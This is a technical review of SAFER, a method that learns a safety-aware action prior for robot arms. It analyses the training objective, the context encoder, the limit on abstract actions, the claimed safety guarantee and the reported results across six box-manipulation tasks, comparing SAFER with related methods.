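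Even over a full training run, the unsafe term can have a substantial effect only if its gradients are sometimes enormous, as they can be when densities are tiny. SAFER trains for 500,000 steps, with a learning rate of 0.0001 in the chosen model, so under plain gradient descent the term could move a parameter by a total of about 0.005 times the term's average gradient. Momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, would raise this roughly tenfold at its usual setting. Slack and colleagues needed safeguards even with these values, which suggests that the gradients did sometimes become enormous.

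A result from image recognition shows the density that the objective targets. In *Positive Difference Distribution for Image Outlier Detection using Normalizing Flows*, Schmier, Koethe and Straehle (2022) trained a flow to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another, with equal weights. They proved that the flow learns the positive part of the difference between the two densities, rescaled to integrate to 1, so the learned density goes to zero where the second dataset is denser. With a weight of λ on the second dataset, the same algebra replaces this difference with the first density minus λ times the second.

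With λ = 0.0001, SAFER therefore reduces a command's density to zero only where the unsafe set is more than 10,000 times as dense as the safe set. Where the recordings include violations but no safe steps, any positive λ is in principle enough to do this, so the unsafe examples should help most in those states. Deleting the unsafe steps would leave the same states with no data.

They help much less with labelling errors. In the earlier example, 450 unlabelled contacts near a wall made up 0.056% of the safe set, while the 8,550 labelled ones made up 4.5% of the unsafe set. Contacts in those states were thus about 81 times as common in the unsafe set, so λ would have to exceed 1/81, or about 0.012, for the labelled contacts to cancel the unlabelled ones. At λ = 0.0001, the labelled contacts cancel less than 1% of the unlabelled contacts' weight.

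The small λ also makes it harder to credit the unsafe examples for SAFER's advantage over the version of PARROT that has a context. Slack and colleagues also trained the two models differently, using PARROT's settings, including the Adam optimizer, for that version and stochastic gradient descent with momentum for SAFER.

### Bounded ways to use unsafe examples

Researchers in other fields have run into the same problem. *Elite-Weighted Supervised Fine-tuning for Goal-Directed Molecular Optimization* (2026) proves that negative weights can make a likelihood-based training loss unbounded below, and shows a loss that crosses zero and keeps falling. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), a paper on making language models forget selected text, shows that plain gradient steps against the unwanted examples send the parameters of a simple logistic model to infinity at a steady rate.

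*RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reverses SAFER's last step. It trains language models on the models' own correct and incorrect answers to mathematics problems, using log p for the correct answers and p for the incorrect ones. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so each incorrect answer's contribution is bounded. After training on one problem set, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 37.0% across seven tests, compared with 25.6% when training discarded the incorrect answers. For a robot's continuous commands, p is a probability density, so −λp still cannot exceed zero, but the problems with units and extreme densities return.

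Schmier and colleagues keep the logarithm but stop an unwanted example from affecting the gradient once its log-density falls below a floor. With a floor of −10, the unsafe command in the worked example, at −1.74, would still influence training, while the one at −18.2 would not. For SAFER, this looks like a better safeguard than freezing the whole term, because it switches off only the examples whose density is already low enough. Nobody appears to have tried it on the box tasks.

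Another option is to compare actions in pairs. Hao, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *FAR*, update a robot's diffusion policy after each failed attempt, and warn that training on negative examples alone can be unstable. Their method first finds the short command sequences after which the estimated value of the situation dropped most. For each one, it samples alternatives from the current policy, discards those that are too similar to the failed sequence or too different from it, and keeps the ones with the highest estimated value. It then minimises

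−log σ(β[ℓ(a⁻) − ℓ(a⁺)]),

where σ is the logistic function, β sets the strength, and ℓ is the denoising error for the failed sequence a⁻ or the alternative a⁺. A low error means that the policy is likely to produce the sequence. The loss never falls below zero, and its gradient fades as the gap between the two errors widens.

Ten such updates between attempts are enough, and they take seconds. On six simulated tasks, Hao and colleagues' method succeeded 63.4% of the time on average, compared with 59.1% for trying again without updates. The spread between runs was 4.5 and 8.0 points, respectively, so the advantage is uncertain. The failures were missed grasps and similar errors rather than safety violations. The loss also depends only on the gap, so in principle both sequences could become less likely.

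The exact density of a flow-matching model is slow to compute, and *ConFlow* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) corrects the training target instead of lowering the density. Flow matching trains a network to predict the velocity that moves a random starting path towards a recorded one in small steps. When a recording contains a collision, ConFlow adds to this target velocity a correction that points away from the collision. The network still minimises squared error, so the loss cannot go below zero. In a simulation of two robots swapping places, where about 30% of the recordings contained collisions, ConFlow produced fewer collisions than ordinary flow matching. But the correction requires a formula for the distance between the robots, whereas SAFER needs only labels.

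### How SAFER infers the context

At each step, the encoder receives the 16 most recent images. A convolutional network turns each image into a vector. A transformer, which can relate any image to any other, combines these vectors and outputs a Gaussian distribution over c, with a mean and a variance for each of its eight independent components. At the start of an episode, when there are fewer than 16 images, zeros fill the empty places, so the encoder has the least information when the arm first moves.

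Suppose the gripper reaches into a box and blocks the camera's view of the right wall. The current image fits both a wide box, where moving right at 1 cm/s is harmless, and a narrow one, where the same move hits the wall. The two flows from the first section give this command a density of 0.18 in the wide box and almost zero in the narrow one. If half the recordings with this image come from each kind of box, a decoder that receives only the current image has to use the average density, 0.09, for both. This is half the correct value for the wide box and millions of times too high for the narrow one.

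An image from eight steps earlier, before the gripper blocked the view, shows how wide the box is. The encoder can use that image to output a different c for each box, and the decoder can then use both flows. The window also shows how the arm is moving, which a single image does not. But once the view has been blocked for 16 steps, no image in the window shows the wall.

During training, the algorithm samples c from the encoder's distribution. At run time, it uses the mean, so the same images and the same abstract action always give the same motor command. This helps the task policy but discards the variance, so the decoder receives the same c whether the distribution is narrow or wide. If the images fit two quite different boxes, the mean may lie between their contexts and match neither.

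A simulated maze experiment in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) suggests that a separate representation for safety is sensible. The maze contained a block visible only in the camera images. The internal representation used for planning lost information about the block, and almost every safe move shared a region of that representation with a hazardous one. A jointly trained representation had the same problem. In a separate safety representation, fewer than half of the safe moves shared a region with a hazardous one, and a filter built on it refused about half as many safe actions for the same rate of missed hazards.

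SAFER's context is only partly separate in this sense. It has its own encoder, but the encoder trains jointly with the decoder on an objective in which the likelihood of safe commands far outweighs the terms involving unsafe ones. The context may therefore contain any information that helps predict the scripted arm's next command, whether or not it matters for safety.

A longer history of images cannot provide information that the camera never records. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes a simulated vehicle that must leave a hot plate before it overheats. With a short history in both cases, a controller using an ordinary colour camera failed, while infrared images, which show heat directly, allowed the learned model to recognise the danger. Past images are probably enough for the box tasks, because the walls are visible at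 some point, but a robot carrying a pot may not be able to tell from images whether the water is boiling.

### Training without the context or its randomness

Slack and colleagues trained SAFER without the context on Tasks 2 and 5 but kept the unsafe examples. Success never exceeded 10% on either task, and violations were high. The text of their paper reports a success rate of at least 60% on both tasks for the full method, but its results table gives 87.4% for Task 2 and only 54.4% for Task 5. The correct figure weakens the comparison slightly but does not change the conclusion, since 54.4% is still more than five times the best result without the context.

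Even PARROT did better on both tasks than SAFER without its context, probably because the unsafe examples hurt performance when the model cannot tell which situation it is in. If an image fits both boxes, moving right appears in both the safe and unsafe sets, so the objective both raises and lowers the density of the same command. However, with such a small λ, the safe examples should easily outweigh the unsafe ones, so the poor result may also reflect unstable training.

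Removing the context also removes the encoder and all the past images. The experiment therefore shows that SAFER needs something in this part of the model, but not that it needs safety information in particular. Information about how the arm is moving might account for some of the gain. Testing a version with the same encoder, trained to predict only the arm's movement, would help separate these explanations.

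Slack and colleagues also tried making c an ordinary vector instead of a random variable and dropping the KL term. Training diverged quickly, even when they varied the number and size of the flow's layers, the learning rate and λ. They conclude that treating c probabilistically stabilises training.

A possible mechanism is that without the KL term, nothing penalises the encoder for outputting arbitrarily large values of c. It could then raise the objective by giving images of violations an extreme context, in which the flow assigns almost no density to the recorded command. If p(c) is a standard Gaussian, the KL term adds half the square of each component's mean, so a component with a mean of 20 adds a penalty of 200. With λ = 0.0001, such a context would raise the objective only if the log-density of the unsafe command fell by more than two million. The random noise also helps, because the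 decoder has to work for a range of nearby contexts instead of memorising one for each recording. The experiment removed the KL term and the noise together, so it does not show which matters more.

### Settings and signs of failure

| Setting | Values tried | Value in the chosen model |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on unsafe actions, λ | 0.0001, 0.00001 | not stated |
| Layers in the flow | 3, 5 | 3 |
| Components of the context | 8, 32, 64 | 8 |
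| Images in the window | 16, 32 | 16 |
| Optimizer | Adam, gradient descent with momentum | gradient descent with momentum |
| Learning rate | 0.0001, 0.00005 | 0.0001 |

Of these settings, the context size, learning rate and optimizer made a clear difference. Training was more stable with 8 context components than with more, which fits the idea that a larger context gives the encoder more ways to raise the objective without learning anything useful. The higher learning rate made training converge much faster with little loss of stability. Training sometimes diverged with Adam, and less often with momentum gradient descent. Slack and colleagues found that the other settings, including λ, made relatively little difference.

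PARROT, which uses the same kind of flow without unsafe examples or a context, worked best with Adam, so the flow is unlikely to be the cause. Adam divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. If a parameter's gradient comes mostly from the unsafe term, this division cancels the small λ, so the parameter moves as fast as if λ were 1. Gradient descent doesn't divide by gradient size, so a small λ keeps those updates small. This could explain the difference, though Slack and colleagues did not test it.

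The objective can rise while the safe command becomes less likely, as it did in the worked example, so its value alone is a poor guide to whether training is working. A better guide is a plot of the average log-densities of the safe and unsafe commands, shown separately and computed on recordings held out from training. In a healthy run, the safe log-density rises and levels off while the unsafe one falls to a moderately low value. If the unsafe log-density keeps falling and the safe one starts to fall with it, training is diverging. Gradients that reach the clipping limit at almost every step are another warning sign.

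The KL term should have its own plot. If it grows steadily, the contexts are drifting towards extreme values. If it drops to nearly zero, the encoder is returning almost the same distribution for every window, and the decoder is again using only the current image.

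## Limiting the abstract actions, and what the limit guarantees

Training makes unsafe commands less likely, but a task policy optimized for reward may still produce them. SAFER therefore restricts the task policy to vectors z whose components all lie between −η and η.

In the one-dimensional example, the flow near the right wall is f(z) = −2 + 0.5z. With η = 1.5, the gripper can only move left there, at 1.25 to 2.75 cm/s. In the middle of the box, where f(z) = 2z, the same limit allows up to 3 cm/s in either direction. The engineers have to choose η before the new task begins, without knowing which commands are unsafe in that task.

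### Choosing the limit from labelled actions

Because the flow is invertible, engineers can find the abstract action behind every recorded command. For each step, they compute the mean context c from the preceding images, then z = f⁻¹(a; s, c), and note the largest absolute component of z. For example, a command with z = (0.3, −1.7, 0.9) lies inside any limit η above 1.7. To choose η, they start with a large value and count the safe and unsafe commands inside it. If the unsafe share is above a chosen target, they reduce η and count again.

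The counts below are invented. The last column shows what the unsafe share would be if the engineers had recorded twice as many violations of the same kind.

| Limit η | Safe commands inside | Unsafe commands inside | Unsafe share | Unsafe share with violations doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 800 | 400 | 33% | 50% |
| 2 | 600 | 150 | 20% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 450 | 60 | 12% | 21% |

With a target of 15%, the procedure stops at 1.5. Going from 3 to 1.5 removes 85% of the unsafe commands, but also removes 44% of the safe ones.

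When the recorded violations double, a limit of 1.5 misses the target, even though the robot, the box and the decoder are unchanged. The percentage of unsafe commands inside the limit depends on how many violations the engineers happened to record, so it is not a violation rate in use. Tightening the limit from η = 3 to 1.5 keeps 56% of safe commands and 15% of unsafe ones, and these fractions do not depend on the mix of safe and unsafe commands in the data. With the same fractions, if only 5% of the commands inside η = 3 had been unsafe, the unsafe share inside 1.5 would be 1.4%.

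The task policy also doesn't choose abstract actions in the same proportions as the recordings. Between 1.5 and 2, the table has 150 safe commands and 90 unsafe ones, so 38% are unsafe. If more reward lies beyond the limit, learning pushes the policy towards the edge. With a limit of 2, a policy that settles there could have a violation rate closer to 38% than to 20%.

The pseudocode from Slack and colleagues shrinks η by drawing a random sample with the target mix from the commands inside the current limit, then setting η to the largest component in the sample. At η = 3 in the example, the sample would need 1,020 safe commands, but only 800 exist. If the code keeps all 800, the outermost safe command sets the new limit, which barely moves. A simpler method would be to sort the commands by their largest component and scan inwards, which would find the limit in one pass.

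The pseudocode also uses the same two datasets to train the prior and to choose η. Training has already lowered the density of those particular violations, so the count of violations inside the limit may be lower than it would be for new ones. Recordings held out from training would give a fairer count. Even then, a count of zero is weak evidence when few commands lie inside the limit. If 300 independent commands include no violations, the true violation rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. The evidence is even weaker when the commands come from consecutive steps of one attempt, because those steps resemble each other and so aren't independent.

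Slack and colleagues expect the limit to carry over to new tasks if the recordings cover most of the situations the robot will meet.

### Calibration and the cost of a tight limit

To test this, Slack and colleagues computed limits for targets of 0%, 15%, 30% and 45%. On each evaluation task, they drew random abstract actions within each limit and measured the percentage of unsafe steps in each run. They conclude that the limits are quite well calibrated, meaning that the measured percentage should stay below the target. However, a limit that is far too strict would also pass this test. And because the actions are random, the test doesn't cover the main danger, a trained policy that favors whichever permitted actions earn the most reward.

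The main experiments provide some evidence about trained policies, because SAFER used the 15% limit in all of them. With SAFER, the arm committed violations at an average of 3.4% of steps on its worst task and 0.01% on its best. However, 15% is a very easy target for these tasks, since every method in the comparison averaged less than that on every task. Even PARROT averaged 12.7% on its worst task, and learning from scratch never averaged above 5.5%.

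Slack and colleagues also trained task policies on Task 5 with a range of limits. A target close to 15% gave the best balance between success and safety. Much tighter limits reduced violations, but they also kept the arm from exploring enough to solve the task. An arm that does nothing useful rarely touches the box, so choosing a limit by violation count alone would make it too tight.

Task 5 is one of the six evaluation tasks, and a sweep like this requires counting violations on it. SAFER's setting doesn't allow that for a new task. On a real robot, engineers would have to set the target using older tasks or accept some damage while tuning it. A sweep on one task also can't show whether 15% is a good target for others.

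Wagenmaker and colleagues put the same kind of limit on the noise input of their diffusion policies, to keep it within the range the decoder was trained on. They found that limits between 1 and 3 generally worked well for learning by trial and error, and limits between 0.5 and 1.5 for learning from fixed recordings, where they tuned the limit separately for each task.

### How the number of components changes the limit

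A limit of 1 keeps 68% of a one-dimensional Gaussian. Every component of z has to satisfy the limit at once, so with n components the share is 0.683 to the power n. Six components, about right for a five-joint arm with a gripper, leave 10%. With 112 components, the share is about 3 in 10¹⁹, which means that a random Gaussian draw will practically never fall inside the limit. Keeping 85% of the Gaussian takes a limit of about 2.2 in six dimensions and 3.2 in 112. (This 85% measures how much of the prior stays available. It doesn't mean that 85% of the permitted commands are safe.)

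A decoder outputs 112 components when it produces eight steps at once for two arms, with seven numbers per arm at each step. Engineers therefore can't reuse the same limit on a different robot or when the decoder produces longer sequences. The share can vary widely, as it did across the settings that Wagenmaker and colleagues used. In their experiments with π0, a large generalist robot policy, the task policy chose 32 numbers and repeated them for every step of the sequence.

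| Task | Components chosen | Limit | Share of Gaussian draws inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a can, one simulated arm | 28 | 1.5 | 1.8% |
| Transport, two simulated arms | 112 | 1 | 3 in 10¹⁹ |
| π0, simulated pick-and-place | 32 | 1 | 0.0005% |
| π0, simulated cube transfer | 32 | 2 | 23% |
| π0, real arm | 32 | 2.5 | 67% |

Learning improved on the original policy in all five cases, so the share of the Gaussian inside the limit is a poor predictor of whether a robot can still learn. A limit can exclude almost every random draw from the Gaussian and still leave enough variety in the commands for the robot to learn.

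The limit also tracks probability less closely as the number of components grows. Limiting each component separately defines a box whose corners are far from its centre. With six components and η = 1.5, the policy may choose z = (1.4, 1.4, 1.4, 1.4, 1.4, 1.4), but not (1.6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), even though the Gaussian density is about a hundred times higher at the forbidden vector.

Moving towards zero is not always safer, either. The Gaussian is densest at zero, but in high dimensions nearly all its samples have a length close to √N, where N is the number of components. A decoder with many inputs therefore learns from noise of almost constant length. *LoRN* (Liu, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of changing that length in world-action models, which predict future video together with the robot's actions. Cosmos3-Edge failed when the noise was more than 5% shorter or longer than usual.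 DreamZero-14B kept working from 0.1 to 1.2 times the usual length and failed by 1.5 times.

If a policy picks noise vectors uniformly from a box with η = 1, they are about 0.58 times the usual length. DreamZero-14B would tolerate noise this short, but Cosmos3-Edge would not. When Liu and colleagues applied Wagenmaker and colleagues' method to the video noise of Cosmos3-Edge, which has 506,880 components, the noise was 0.003 times the usual length and the robot never succeeded.

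Their own method controls the length instead of the components. The task policy chooses only a direction d, a vector of length 1, which the method mixes with a fresh Gaussian sample g:

z = √(1 − k²) · g + k√N · d.

For any strength k between 0 and 1, the expected squared length is N, as in training. However, g is random and unbounded, so the method sets no hard boundary on what the robot can do. Length is probably a smaller problem in SAFER because its flow has far fewer inputs and its Gaussian samples vary considerably in length.

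### Priors with a bounded base distribution

A Gaussian is unbounded, so limiting the abstract actions requires choosing a cutoff. *Let Offline RL Flow* (Akimov, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2022) avoids this choice by replacing the Gaussian with a uniform distribution between −1 and 1 for each component. In the direction from commands to abstract actions, the flow's last layer is a tanh function, which maps any number into that range. The task policy also ends in a tanh and can use the whole range.

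They trained each design on fixed recordings of simulated walking and running robots and compared the rewards, but did not measure safety. On the running robot, a policy with a Gaussian base and no limit did much worse than one with a uniform base, even though both flows had fitted the recordings almost equally well. On a two-legged walker, the best limit for a Gaussian base was 3, 2 or 1, depending on the dataset, and the uniform base beat all three. Each result averages only three runs, and on one of the datasets the choice of limit made little difference.

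Akimov and colleagues argue that a policy in the bounded space should not be able to generate actions outside the training distribution. But the flow is still invertible, so every command has an abstract action. For the flow near the right wall, moving right at 1 cm/s took z = 6 with a Gaussian base and takes about z = 0.999999998 with a uniform base. Single-precision arithmetic, which most neural networks use, cannot distinguish that number from 1. Bounding the space makes very rare commands almost impossible to find, which is often good enough in practice.

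It does not exclude dangerous commands that are plausible under the prior. If wrong labels or poor generalisation lead the prior to give 10% of its probability in some state to commands that make the robot hit the wall, those commands fill 10% of the box. To exclude them, engineers would have to bring back a limit and choose it from labelled examples. In one dimension, this limit would be equivalent to the one on the Gaussian, since η = 1.5 on a Gaussian corresponds to 0.87 on the uniform distribution.

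### The proposition that some limit is safe

Slack and colleagues also offer a theoretical guarantee. According to their proposition, there is an η for which every permitted abstract action is safe, in every state and context:

ω(s, f(z; s, c)) = 0 for all z in (−η, η), all s and all c.

The proof, which they label a sketch, assumes that every state has at least one safe action and that the prior is optimal for its training objective. They take optimality to mean that every safe action is much more likely than every unsafe one. The Gaussian density falls with distance from zero. They argue that unsafe actions have a lower density, so their abstract actions must lie further from zero, and some η separates them from the safe ones.

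The argument works for the straight-line flows in the running example. Within one state, their slope is constant, so the commands with the highest density are also the ones with the smallest z.

The second assumption is harder to accept. A flow's density changes gradually from one command to the next, so a safe command and an unsafe one close to it have almost the same density. The assumption also requires a high density for every harmless command, including useless ones that no successful recording contains. And the training objective has no maximum, so no prior is optimal for it.

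The conclusion could still be true without these assumptions. Because the flow is continuous, if z = 0 gives a safe command with some margin in a given state, a small enough limit makes every permitted command in that state safe. For the proposition to hold, this must be true in every state and context, and a single positive limit must work for all of them. A prior can fail both conditions even if it gives safe commands a high density.

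### High density does not mean a small z

The density of a command depends on the flow's slope as well as on z. In one dimension, it is the Gaussian density at z divided by the slope. For example, if the flow in some state has a slope of 20 at z = 0.2 and 0.1 at z = 2, the first command has a density of 0.391 / 20 = 0.02 and the second has a density of 0.054 / 0.1 = 0.54. The second is 27 times as dense, although its z is ten times as far from zero. If the first command is unsafe and the second is safe, the prior correctly assigns the safe command a higher density, but a limit of 1 on the magnitude of z allows the unsafe command and excludes the safe one.

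Better training might not fix this. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) proves that in a space of two or more dimensions, a continuous, invertible transformation can swap the densities of any two points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The transformation twists a small region so that the two points trade places.

Applying the twist to abstract actions gives two flows that assign the same density to every command in a state but place some commands at different values of z. SAFER's objective depends on the flow only through these densities, so it gives both flows the same score. The same unsafe command may therefore lie far from z = 0 in one flow and close to it in the other. A small three-layer network is unlikely to learn such a twist by accident, but the objective does not prevent it.

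### Two safe routes around an obstacle

Steep slopes near zero arise when a task has more than one good solution. For example, an arm might move forward at a fixed speed towards an obstacle, which it passes safely if it also moves left or right at more than 1 cm/s. The arm moves left at about 2 cm/s in half of the recordings and right at about 2 cm/s in the other half.

In one dimension, a flow maps z = 0 to the median command. Here the median is a sideways speed of zero, which sends the arm straight into the obstacle. Every limit allows z = 0, so no limit is safe.

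Tightening the limit increases the share of permitted z values that produce dangerous speeds. These speeds run from −1 to 1 cm/s, and a flow whose slope cannot exceed 20 needs an interval of z at least 0.1 wide to cross them. If that interval runs from −0.05 to 0.05, it takes up 5% of the permitted range at η = 1, 50% at η = 0.1 and 100% at η = 0.05. SAFER's procedure for choosing η is based on the opposite assumption, that shrinking the limit removes unsafe commands faster than safe ones.

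If about 58% of the recordings go left, the crossing moves to around z = 0.2, because 58% of the Gaussian lies below that value. The command there has a density of about 0.02, as in the example with a slope of 20. A limit of 0.1 would now be safe, but it would allow only the left-hand route, so the robot would be stuck on a task where something else blocks the left side.

With several motors, the flow is less constrained, and z = 0 may map to a command on one of the routes. But the box of permitted vectors is still connected, and a continuous function maps any connected set to a connected set. If unsafe commands separate the left-hand route from the right-hand one, any limit that allows both routes also allows unsafe commands between them. A robot that can stop may avoid this problem, because slow, harmless commands can connect the two routes.

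Experiments with generative models show the same bridges. *Resampling Base Distributions of Normalizing Flows* (2021) fitted a Real NVP, the type of flow SAFER uses, to a distribution with separate peaks, and the learned model left thin bridges of probability between them. *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows* (2019) proves that when the target consists of separate pieces, a flow with a Gaussian base can approach it only if the flow or its inverse becomes arbitrarily steep. The survey *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (2019) notes that a base with as many peaks as the target would avoid the problem. However, such a base would have no single centre around which to place a limit.

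According to *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (2026), flow-matching models, a newer type of decoder, also build bridges between peaks, and these bridges can represent physically forbidden states. A bridge does little harm when z is sampled from the Gaussian, because samples rarely land on it. But a task policy can keep choosing values of z on the bridge if they earn reward.

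### One limit for every state

Different states need different limits. In the middle of the box, with f(z) = 2z, suppose that speeds up to 5 cm/s are safe, which allows η = 2.5. Near the right wall, with f(z) = −2 + 0.5z, any leftward move is safe, which allows η = 4. In a narrow slot, the flow might be f(z) = 0.5z and the highest safe speed 0.4 cm/s, which allows only η = 0.8. A single limit for all three states has to be 0.8, so in the middle of the box the arm can move at no more than 1.6 cm/s, about a third of the safe speed there.

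SAFER's procedure avoids such a strict limit because it uses only the overall share of unsafe commands, which can be low even when some states are dangerous. At η = 1.5 in the earlier table, 60 of 510 permitted commands were unsafe. Suppose 100 of the 510 came from states near a wall, and 50 of those were unsafe. The unsafe share would then be 50% near the wall and about 2% elsewhere. The overall share of about 12% meets the target, but the per-step requirement W(s) ≤ ε applies to each state separately.

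Choosing the noise separately in each state avoids the compromise. In *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization*, Chen, Ruan and Kingston (2026) search at every decision for noise whose decoded actions satisfy the current constraints. In their illustration, they trace the violating actions back to the noise that produces them, then move only those noise samples. Their method needs an explicit formula for each constraint, which SAFER's setting does not provide.

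### A safe step can lead to an unavoidable violation

Even a limit that permitted only safe commands would guarantee safety only one step at a time. For example, a gripper might be 2 cm from the wall and moving towards it at 10 cm/s, with brakes that can slow it by at most 20 cm/s every second. It needs 2.5 cm to stop, so no command can prevent contact, although SAFER labels every step before contact as safe. In the state just before contact, no action is safe, which breaks the first assumption of the proposition.

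A method can rule this out only if it accounts for where each command takes the robot, as control barrier functions and reachability analysis do. The limit on z accounts for the robot's momentum only to the extent that the decoder has learned about it from the images.

The robot may also fail to follow a safe command exactly. Chen and colleagues tested a method that corrects a planned path directly, in a simulation where a robot pushes a block past obstacles. The corrected path points were collision-free, but the robot still violated the constraints in 28% of episodes when it knew its exact state and in 24% when it used images. The corrected paths ran along the edge of the forbidden areas, and the controller could not track them closely enough to stay out.

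### What the limit still provides

With a limit, the decoder and η fix the set of possible commands in each state before learning starts, and no reward can move the policy outside that set. In the example near the right wall, a policy with η = 1.5 cannot move right, however long it trains. This guarantee holds only while the encoder infers the correct context. If it infers a wide box when the box is narrow, the limit applies to the wrong flow.

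Engineers can therefore inspect the permitted commands in advance. They can decode abstract actions from across the box, including its corners, in many recorded states and check the resulting commands against limits that don't depend on the new task, such as a maximum speed or force. Including vectors close to zero would reveal commands that fall between two routes. This check covers only the recorded states, but it tests the decoder directly instead of inferring safety from the size of z.

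The sweep on Task 5 is the most direct evidence that the limit itself reduces violations, because Slack and colleagues varied only η and kept the same prior. In their other comparisons, SAFER also differs from PARROT in its training data and context.

A limit on the abstract actions may be most useful when it only keeps them where the decoder has seen examples, and safety is handled separately. *Latent Barrier Steering* (Zhang, Li and da Silva, 2026) keeps the abstract action within such a region around the centre, but does not treat the region as safe. It defines an abstract action as safe if its decoded path keeps a required distance from every obstacle, so the set of safe actions can have any shape. The method moves the abstract action towards paths with more clearance, then corrects any part of the path that is still too close to an obstacle.

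This method handles the case of two routes better because it can switch to the other route instead of bending a blocked one. However, its main guarantees apply only to separate points along the path, and they assume that the decoded path changes gradually with z, which training encourages but does not ensure. As with the per-state search, someone also has to write a formula for the danger. If nobody can, engineers have to choose a limit from labelled examples, and the resulting percentage describes those examples rather than the robot's future behaviour.

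## Training the task policy and testing its safety

Once the decoder, the encoder and the limit η are in place, Slack and colleagues train only the task policy, using ordinary soft actor-critic on each new task.

### One control step

Each step of SAFER's run-time loop works as follows:

1. The encoder reads the window of recent images and outputs a distribution over the safety context. The program takes its mean, c.
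2. The task policy reads the current image s. The program samples an abstract action z from the policy's output, with every component between −η and η.
3. The decoder computes the motor command a = f(z; s, c), and the arm executes it.
4. The simulator returns the next image s′, the reward r and the violation label ω.
5. The program stores s, z, r and s′ for learning, and adds the image to the window in place of the oldest one.

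Suppose η = 1.5 and the gripper is near the right wall, where the flow from the earlier examples is f(z) = −2 + 0.5z. If the task policy outputs z = 0.8, the gripper moves left at 1.6 cm/s. The program stores 0.8 rather than the speed, because the learning algorithm treats z as the action.

The task policy never receives c. If the gripper hides the wall, the same image could come from a wide box, where f(z) = 2z and the same z moves the gripper right at 1.6 cm/s. Each task has only one box, so the task policy can learn what z does there, as long as the encoder keeps inferring the same c. If c drifts during an episode, the same abstract action produces a different movement, and the task policy's input doesn't show the change. Giving the task policy c as a second input would be a simple fix.

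The published pseudocode adds each image to the window only after the arm has moved. If the pseudocode is followed literally, the encoder infers the context for the first move from a window of zeros, although the paper's definition of the window includes the current image.

### One learning update

Soft actor-critic draws a random batch of stored steps. For each step, it moves its estimate of the return, Q(s, z), towards

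r + γ[Q(s′, z′) − κ log π(z′ | s′)],

where z′ is a fresh sample from the task policy and κ sets how much randomness is worth. If γ is 0.99, the reward is −1 and the bracket comes to −10, the target is −10.9. A second update shifts the task policy towards abstract actions with higher estimates, again with a bonus for randomness.

Neither update uses the violation label. Suppose a careful lift takes 20 steps, and dragging the object up along the wall takes 12 steps, eight of them in contact with the box. Without discounting, the careful lift earns −18 and the drag earns −10, so training will favour the drag if some sequence of permitted abstract actions produces it.

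All of SAFER's protection must therefore come from the prior and its limit. The arm also learns nothing about safety from its mistakes, because the decoder stays fixed during training. Violations may still fall, but only as a side effect, for instance if the arm gets the object out sooner when it moves freely.

### Results on six tasks

Slack and colleagues trained a task policy for 50,000 steps on each of six tasks, using the 15% limit. They compared SAFER with four alternatives:

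- soft actor-critic from scratch, which outputs motor commands directly
- PARROT, with its prior trained only on safe steps from successful attempts
- PARROT with a context, trained on the same safe data
- exploring with the prior, which takes about 90% of its commands from SAFER's decoder and the rest from a soft actor-critic agent that outputs motor commands.

The first table gives average success rates in per cent.

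| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| PARROT | 0.0 | 12.8 | 25.7 | 16.1 | 33.9 | 6.3 |
| PARROT with context | 5.0 | 24.2 | 27.0 | 0.7 | 7.3 | 12.0 |
| Exploring with the prior | 1.8 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| SAFER | 21.0 | 87.4 | 89.3 | 28.1 | 54.4 | 83.3 |

The second gives the total number of violations in 50,000 steps, with the standard deviation between runs.

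| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 2,045 ± 236 | 876 ± 117 | 1,055 ± 216 | 2,736 ± 147 | 2,188 ± 405 | 756 ± 293 |
| PARROT | 6,332 ± 3,026 | 307 ± 291 | 13 ± 21 | 541 ± 461 | 2,414 ± 314 | 932 ± 844 |
| PARROT with context | 5,929 ± 2,964 | 1,576 ± 1,208 | 1,039 ± 777 | 5,056 ± 1,778 | 2,796 ± 624 | 2,085 ± 1,951 |
| Exploring with the prior | 6,203 ± 551 | 2,240 ± 634 | 2,867 ± 853 | 4,525 ± 826 | 4,669 ± 542 | 2,596 ± 703 |
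| SAFER | 610 ± 184 | 51 ± 61 | 10 ± 14 | 455 ± 470 | 1,707 ± 292 | 7 ± 9 |

SAFER has the highest average success rate and the fewest average violations on every task. Its violations range from 7 (0.01% of steps) on Task 6 to 1,707 (3.4%) on Task 5.

SAFER averages fewer violations than PARROT on all six tasks, which would happen only about once in 64 times if the two methods were equally safe. This consistency is stronger evidence than the differences on individual tasks, which are less certain. The differences are clearest on Tasks 1 and 5. On Task 6, the difference is only slightly larger than PARROT's standard deviation, and on Task 2 it is smaller. On Tasks 3 and 4, it is well within the spread between runs.

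On Task 5, SAFER was not much safer than learning from scratch without a prior. It averaged 1,707 violations compared with 2,188, and the ranges of one standard deviation overlap. PARROT averaged more violations than learning from scratch on Tasks 1, 5 and 6, but only the difference on Task 1 is large compared with the spread. A prior that brings the arm into the box more often also gives it more chances to touch the sides.

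The success rates should be read with similar caution. Slack and colleagues report standard deviations between 0.0 and 0.3, which are probably fractions, so 0.2 would mean 20 percentage points. If so, SAFER's 12-point lead over PARROT on Task 4 is within the spread, while its leads on Tasks 2, 3 and 6 are much larger. The paper does not report how many runs each average covers.

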